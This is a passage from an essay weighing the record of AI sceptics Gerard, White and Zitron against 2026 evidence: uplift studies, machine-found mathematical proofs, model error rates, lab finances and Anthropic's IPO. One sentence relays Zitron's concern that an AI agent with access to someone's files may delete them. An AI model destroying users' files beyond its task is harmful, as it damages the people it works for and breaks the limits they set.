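A survey from the same spring shows why METR doesn't rely on self-reports alone. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI made them three times as fast and their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed gains of tenfold or more. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both were exaggerating.

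METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes closest to testing Gerard's strapline. In this small pilot, METR randomly gave people one of two Anthropic models and eight hours of working time to make a training script run faster. People using the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 did in eight. The newer model was a good deal better on this task, but the pilot didn't measure how much either model helps, because nobody worked without AI.

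METR also spent 11 weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic itself. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. These findings don't refute the 2025 slowdown, but they do make it a poor guide to the tools programmers were using a year later.

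### His position in 2026

Gerard appeared on Stilgherrian's podcast in October 2024, in an episode called "The 9pm AI Just Doesn't Work", with the hashtag "#NotAllAI". He returned in February 2026 to discuss the AI bubble, and Stilgherrian's photo caption described him as patiently waiting for it to burst.

In a September 2026 interview on the New Zealand podcast 1/200, titled *The AI Scam and the Coming Crash*, Gerard stressed that AI is above all a financial and economic story and "not really a tech story", according to the host's summary. He thinks the large companies' language models can't support a viable industry, and that the people behind them are keeping the scheme going until they can sell their worthless shares. He expects the crash to cause something worse than a recession, and advises people to start helping those around them. The notes for an episode of the podcast Stupid Sexy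 Privacy also present his view that the AI bubble, like crypto, is a scam funded by venture capitalists.

This is more a change of emphasis than a change of mind. In 2023 he and Castor had already written that the important questions were who was getting paid and who was getting ripped off. Some of METR's later findings do not undermine an argument that puts money first, because a tool can save programmers time and still lose money for the company that sells it. Critics without Gerard's history in crypto make a similar argument. In *AI's 'existential risks' are all hype*, McNamee (2026), a former investor in Google and Facebook, also dismisses the idea that rogue AI will kill people and calls a financial bubble the greatest danger.

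According to the 1/200 summary, the bubble must burst "at some point", but Gerard gives no date there. The notes for Stupid Sexy Privacy include a line about everyone "eating out of soup cans this time next year", but this is the show's joke, not Gerard's forecast. Without a date, his prediction is hard to disprove, because he can explain each further year of the boom as the sellers delaying the crash.

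## How well the comparison with crypto has held up

As part of the comparison between AI and crypto, Gerard predicted a crash but gave no date. He and White also made claims about what AI tools could not do, and the results of 2026 are more direct evidence about those claims than about the predicted crash.

### What the tools can now do

In April 2024, White wrote that a language model would not come up with new ideas or design a whole project for anyone. She described a Microsoft advertisement, in which someone asks for a 3D open-world game in one sentence, as "pure fantasy". In 2023, Castor and Gerard had predicted that more data would not make an autocomplete think like a person.

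Mathematics is a hard test of the claim about ideas. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) explains that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, rather than an ordinary paper. A day later, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Several independent programs had accepted it, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

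Earlier, in September, an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, showing that the standard equations for moving fluids can break down. It was the second of the seven million-dollar Millennium Prize Problems to be solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI published the proof with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about how much room is needed to turn a needle, in every dimension. Human mathematicians had proved it in three dimensions in 2025.

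It is harder to say whether these proofs contain new ideas. Romero reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Williams thinks it is too early to know whether the proof holds insights that mathematicians can use elsewhere. An earlier AI proof, of a weaker statement called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, is easier to judge because human experts have unpacked it. One mathematician described its implications as "staggering" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

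White based her claim on the view that a model can only offer a mashup of other people's thinking. But the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people value the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof would need either a new kind of mathematics or a connection between fields nobody had connected before. A connection between two existing fields is a mashup, and mathematicians count it as an idea. White may still be right about how the models work, but if recombination can settle a question that had been open for 167 years, her description no longer shows what they can't do.

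Castor and Gerard's prediction holds if read narrowly. Developers have added more than data, for instance by letting a model run its own code and try again until the tests pass, and a correct proof doesn't show that the model thinks like a person. But the prediction was a poor guide to what an "autocomplete" would achieve. Many others also expected too little. Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, and a panel of forecasters with good records gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026.

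White's claim about designing projects has held up less well. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the programmer Dan Luu describes using AI to build a new engine for searching text by pattern, with its own compiler, and then to adapt a popular search program to run faster on his machine. This took minutes of human time, and he thinks hiring people to do it would once have cost over a million dollars. That is one programmer's estimate, but the project is far beyond anything White found Copilot good for.

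Games are a less clear case. In October 2026, 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that hobbyists were using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial games from the finished programs. This used to take teams of volunteers years. But a rebuilt game copies an existing design, so it doesn't show that a one-sentence request can produce a good new game, which is the promise White mocked in the advertisement.

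### Where the critics' doubts still apply

According to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*, rebuilding games suits AI because a computer can automatically compare the result with the original. If a program rejects each mistake, a model can make thousands of them along the way and nobody has to trust it. Mathematics in Lean has the same advantage, but most office work can't be checked this way.

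In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published in November 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, struggled to pick out the main findings and preferred their own work to better work by people. Two Claude models did analyse a data centre as well as a contractor would, which is better than White's comparison of AI to a sloppy intern would suggest.

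False answers remain common too. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, measures how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact. In November it reported, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, that GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest setting guessed on 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, not 59% of all questions. The firm's October figures, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Castor and Gerard's description of language models as autocomplete suggests that guessing is unavoidable, which is hard to reconcile with such a wide spread. But a buyer can't rely on a very capable model not to guess. White's advice to check the output carefully for errors still holds wherever a program can't do the checking.

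Williams suggests that skill at mathematics and coding may not carry over to other work, so a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Epoch AI's results are some evidence for this, although the best score was not far below the standard.

### Sales and losses

White also wrote that nobody could build a hundred-billion-dollar industry on a technology that is only "kind of useful". Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web). At these rates, the two companies would take in $108 billion a year. This total is rough because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full and OpenAI usually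 does not (*OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, Axios). It also leaves out every other company that sells AI.

Measured by sales, then, the industry has reached White's figure. She could reply that the tools have become more than kind of useful, which would mean that her rule was sound and she underestimated the technology, or that an industry does not count as built until it covers its costs.

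Neither company has got that far. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the quarter, spending about $2.09 for every dollar it received. Its sales may also have stalled. Fortune relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that they had stayed near $50 billion a year for two months (*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*), though OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter as its costs jumped, and it returned to an operating loss. The accounts it first made public in October showed revenue of $16.3 billion and a net loss of $80.7 billion, according to the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. A net loss includes items unrelated to running the business, so the operating figures are a better guide to whether selling AI is profitable.

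Even an operating loss does not prove the argument Doctorow took from Zitron, that each new customer makes the losses worse. A company could charge more for an answer than the answer costs to produce and still lose billions on training its next model, in which case new customers would reduce the loss. Distinguishing the two situations would require a breakdown of the costs, since the total loss can be the same in both.

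### Why a useful technology can still be a bubble

On 19 November 2026, Anthropic became the first major AI lab to sell its shares to the public, while OpenAI remained private. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the shares went on sale at $83, opened at $111.50 and ended the day at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion.

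That price is about 26 times Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Microsoft, which is very profitable, is priced at about 11 times its revenue by the same measure. Anthropic's shareholders are therefore paying for years of future growth.

A bubble is a price that later earnings cannot justify, and one can form around an excellent product. British investors lost fortunes on railway shares in the 1840s, but the railways went on carrying passengers. Amazon's shares fell by more than 90% after the dot-com boom while its customers kept ordering books. Investors in AI could also lose money on a useful product if growth slowed, or if competition pushed prices so low that most of the benefit went to customers rather than shareholders.

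The comparison with crypto is weakest on what would remain after a crash. A token's holder usually has nothing left to use once buyers abandon it, whereas someone else can buy a failed AI company's computers and run its models. Luu likewise expects that a crash would change who gets rich without undoing what current models can do. Gerard could therefore be right about the shares even if AI doesn't resemble crypto in this respect.

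The listing partly supports and partly weakens his claim that insiders are keeping the scheme going until they can sell. Public trading eventually lets early investors sell. But Anthropic first had to submit its accounts to American regulators in a prospectus, which Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) updated on 2 November. American law lets investors sue over false statements in a prospectus, and FTX's customers never had one. Disclosure makes outright fraud harder, but investors can still pay too much.

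### Zitron's case and his record

Gerard, Rosenthal and Doctorow have all used Zitron's work on AI finances, so his reliability matters to their arguments. His position is milder than his reputation suggests. *The AI Hater's Manifesto* (Zitron, 2026) calls language models interesting and concedes that they can speed up small tasks. He objects that nobody can trust them to be right every time, that an agent with access to someone's files may delete them, and that the cost is inexcusable. By his count, the industry has spent more than a trillion dollars on data centres and equipment.

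Zitron occasionally tries the tools himself. One took half an hour to help him fix an add-on for his son's Minecraft. Another installed a modification that sort of worked, then broke several things when he asked for controller support. These are small tests by someone who expects little, and they contrast with Luu's search engine. But his argument that the tools have some use, but not enough to justify their drawbacks, is close to White's, though he is mainly concerned with money.

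In 2026, Luu checked how Zitron's predictions had turned out. He had ChatGPT compile a list, without asking for right or wrong ones, and read or skimmed the posts it linked to. He removed items where he thought ChatGPT had misread Zitron, along with predictions that were unfalsifiable or trivially true, and scored only those whose outcome was known. Luu had earlier reviewed predictions by well-known futurists, including Ray Kurzweil, and found them mostly wrong. He doesn't work for an AI lab and holds AI shares mainly through index funds.

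The example he examines most closely is a talk from November 2024. Zitron described Meta as "kind of a dying company" and said that firms such as Google and Microsoft were pushing AI into everything because they no longer knew how to grow. Luu compared this with their accounts:

| Company | Revenue, 2025 | Growth | Revenue, first half of 2026 | Growth | Operating profit, first half of 2026 | Growth |
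|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $201bn | 22% | $117bn | 30% | $42bn | 10% |
| Alphabet (Google) | $403bn | 15% | $230bn | 23% | $80bn | 30% |
| Microsoft | $305bn | 17% | $173bn | 18% | $79bn | 19% |

Zitron had relied on an outside estimate that Facebook was losing users, which Luu considers an outlier that Meta's own reports contradict. Other predictions failed as clearly. Zitron said that Google's chief executive deserved to lose his job for forecasting 500 million users for Gemini, but it reached 750 million. He argued that the coding company Cursor had no realistic buyer, but it sold for $60 billion. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Luu quotes, found that Zitron had counted ten days in March twice and treated two autumn months as one when estimating Anthropic's 2025 revenue. Zitron had found the low total suspicious, but the discrepancy disappeared once Lee corrected the dates.

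Luu concludes that Zitron's predictions and reasoning are both wrong, and that his certainty makes the record worse. But ChatGPT chose the sample, and Luu expects his post to contain errors. The financial results of Meta, Google and Microsoft show that those companies weren't dying, as Zitron had claimed, but most of their income doesn't come from selling chatbots. Some of Microsoft's and Google's growth comes from renting computers to AI companies, and would disappear if those companies ran out of money. Luu also leaves out the forecast that matters most to Zitron's readers, an eventual crash, because its outcome isn't known.

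Luu was fairer to Zitron on one prediction than a Reddit user who had counted it as a failure because OpenAI did not collapse within two years. Luu found that Zitron had said OpenAI would either collapse or raise a great deal more money, and it raised the money. Luu left the prediction out of the score because it could hardly have failed.

The review does not cover White or Gerard, so it is not evidence of how often they are right. It is indirectly relevant to Gerard where he takes a figure from Zitron, and a careful reader would look for the original accounts in those cases.

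### People who rejected crypto and took up AI

Castor and Gerard emphasized the investors who moved from crypto to AI. In July 2025, the designer and author Christina Wodtke pointed instead to the people who built the early web. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), she said they had given blockchains "the sniff test" and ignored NFTs, but were now coding with AI as excitedly as beginners. She agreed with the critics about the inflated claims, the bad actors and the investors who will fund anything with AI in its pitch, but thought all of this was normal for a technology that matters.

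Wodtke gives no count to support her impression. Excitement is also a doubtful measure of usefulness, since people can misjudge how much AI helps them, as they did in METR's trial. Still, her observation answers the argument from shared investors, because anyone who holds it against AI that crypto's backers like it should also give some weight to the fact that many of crypto's doubters do too.

Casey Newton, who had interviewed White about crypto, made a broader complaint in December 2024 in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. He divided AI's critics into those who think it is "fake and sucks" and those who think it is real and dangerous, and put himself in the second group. He cited ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users and uses of AI such as restoring the voice of a patient with the nerve disease ALS. He also pointed to technology companies' plans to spend a quarter of a trillion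 dollars on AI infrastructure the next year, though he admitted that investors had misjudged crypto too. He feared that people who expected language models to go the way of NFTs would not prepare for the harm that capable ones could do.

Newton attributed the NFT view to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models. Marcus denied holding it in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*. He thinks AI is real, language models are overrated, and AGI will come, but not soon and not from scaling up language models alone. He also rejected the division, because a stupid system can still be dangerous if it produces propaganda or discriminates against job applicants. In a second reply, *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, he wrote that the sceptics had never denied all progress and that the question was whether the benefits outweighed the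 costs. The technology critic Paris Marx wrote in Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* that the public debate often excludes critics until a technology's harms are too obvious to ignore.

Marcus described what sceptics believe more accurately than Newton did. White fits neither of Newton's groups, since she thinks the tools work and are already causing harm. Newton's first label fits Gerard better, at least judging by his appearance in a podcast episode called "The 9pm AI Just Doesn't Work".

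Newton was closer than Marcus about where the technology was going. Marcus expected gains from more data and computing power to keep shrinking. In December 2024, less than two years before the Riemann proof, he listed mathematical reasoning among the weaknesses that nobody had come close to solving robustly. He can fairly say that the proof did not come from a language model alone, because Lean checked it, and he had long argued for systems that use language models as one tool among several.
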